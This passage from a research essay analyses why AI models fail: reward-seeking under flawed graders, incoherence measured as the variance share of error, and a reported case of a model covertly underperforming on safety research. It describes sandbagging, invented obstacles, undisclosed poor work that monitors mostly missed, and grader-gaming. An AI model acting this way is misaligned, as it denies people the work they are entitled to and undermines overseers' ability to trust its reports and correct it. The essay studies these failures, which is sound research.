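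The same calculation applies to any strategy that works in every environment, including "work out what the user wants and do that". Varied training environments favour general strategies over habits specific to one environment, but they don't determine which general strategy the model learns unless some of them reward one and not the other. Flawed graders favour the wrong strategy, because they give more reward to a model that aims for a high grade than to one that aims to do what the user wants.

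Reward-seeking weakens the usual remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to vary the training environment. Moving the coin around during training penalises an agent that always heads for the right-hand end of the level. But each new environment has its own grader, and a reward-seeker can do well by working out what that grader rewards.

### Incoherence as an alternative to a wrong goal

So far, we have looked for a goal behind each failure. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) raises the possibility that capable models will more often fail by acting without any consistent goal. It frames this in terms of repeated runs of the same task, dividing a model's error into bias, which the runs have in common, and variance, which differs from run to run. A model's incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

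For a multiple-choice question, one can write each answer as a list of zeros with a 1 in the chosen position. If $p$ is the list of average frequencies with which the model chooses each option and $t$ is the correct answer, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{\lVert p - t \rVert^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is D. A model that always answers B has an error of 2, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that picks A, B or C at random also has an error of 2, but 1.33 comes from bias and 0.67 from variance, so its incoherence is a third. Both models are wrong every time, but only the first has a consistent tendency that could indicate a wrong goal.

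In the experiments, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent, and in several settings they were less so. If the trend continues, failures on long tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Some results from the other tests fit this view. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the useless key in some runs but ignored it in most, and Højmark and colleagues report that a model's stated reasoning about graders often doesn't match its final action.

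A model's behaviour can vary between runs even when it has a consistent goal, however. A reward-seeker that is unsure what the grader rewards may guess differently in different runs, and so behave differently while pursuing the same thing. The late o3 checkpoint can illustrate how large this effect might be. Suppose that half of its runs started from the belief that the grader rewards completion, and it broke its promise in 87% of them, while the other half started from the opposite belief, and it broke its promise in 9%. The overall rate would be 48%, which looks like a coin toss. But the difference between the two beliefs would account for about 61% of the variance, and an observer who knew the belief behind each run could predict most of the outcomes.

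Bias is an equally imperfect sign of a goal. The corridor policy that always outputs *right* fails in the same way every time, so its error is pure bias, even if it is only a stuck device. A shared misconception or a missing ability can also produce consistent errors. Splitting error into bias and variance is therefore most useful as a first step. There may be no wrong goal to find if nearly all of the error is variance and remains unpredictable after researchers account for the model's beliefs. If much of the error is bias, researchers can use the other tests to look for its cause.

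The share of variance is also a poor measure of harm. A model could make many random mistakes, most of which somebody notices and corrects, and a few consistent ones that all push in the same direction. Its incoherence would be high, but the consistent mistakes could still do more damage.

### Why one model did worse on safety research

More than one of these explanations could fit a recent case from OpenAI. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no such difference.

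There are at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| **Inability** | The result is the same under both framings. |
| **Incoherence** | Results vary from run to run, but neither framing is consistently worse. |
| **Ethical doubt** | The drop is largest in ethically dubious tasks and disappears in plainly harmless safety work. |
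| **Reward-seeking** | The drop changes when the model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. |
| **A goal of weakening oversight** | The drop also affects harmless tasks if they would make AI systems easier to control. |

Inability explains most of the failures but not the difference between the two framings. The model left about 84% of the items unfinished even under the more favourable framing, so at most 6 of the 90 percentage points of failure in safety research are due to the framing. But if the tasks were well matched, the model could complete at least 16% of the items. It completed 10% of the safety items, so its goal-directedness on them was $10/16$, or about 0.63, on a scale where 0 means completing nothing and 1 means completing 16%. Incoherence may also explain many individual failures, but it doesn't explain a consistent difference between two framings, which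 is a form of bias.

Ethical doubt has the most direct support, because OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would trouble many people, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. But a model might produce ethical objections to justify a reluctance that has another source, so the association isn't proof. Researchers could test this by keeping the code the same and changing only its purpose, so that it helps a model evade a monitor in one version and repairs the monitor in the other.

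The repaired monitor would also help separate ethical doubt from a goal of weakening oversight, since only the second gives a model a reason to do that job badly. However, a model might sincerely object on ethical grounds to monitoring other AI systems, in which case the two explanations would describe the same motive.

Reward-seeking is harder to assess. The difference between the framings grew during reinforcement learning, as the grader gap did in o3, but many traits can grow during training. A reward-seeker would also need some reason to expect a reward for poor work, such as having learned that graders penalise help with dubious requests. Contrastive documents could test this directly. One copy of the model would learn that the grader rewards full effort on safety research and that the developers prefer caution, and a second copy would learn the reverse. If the drop followed the grader's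 supposed preference, the model's ethical objections would look more like a prediction about its reward.

OpenAI did not find the exact cause. On the published evidence, ethical doubt best explains why the model did less of the work, but it doesn't explain the secrecy. A model that objected to a task could have refused openly and completed just as few items. The invented obstacles are a separate failure, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed them, so training that relied on those monitors would have had little chance to correct the behaviour.
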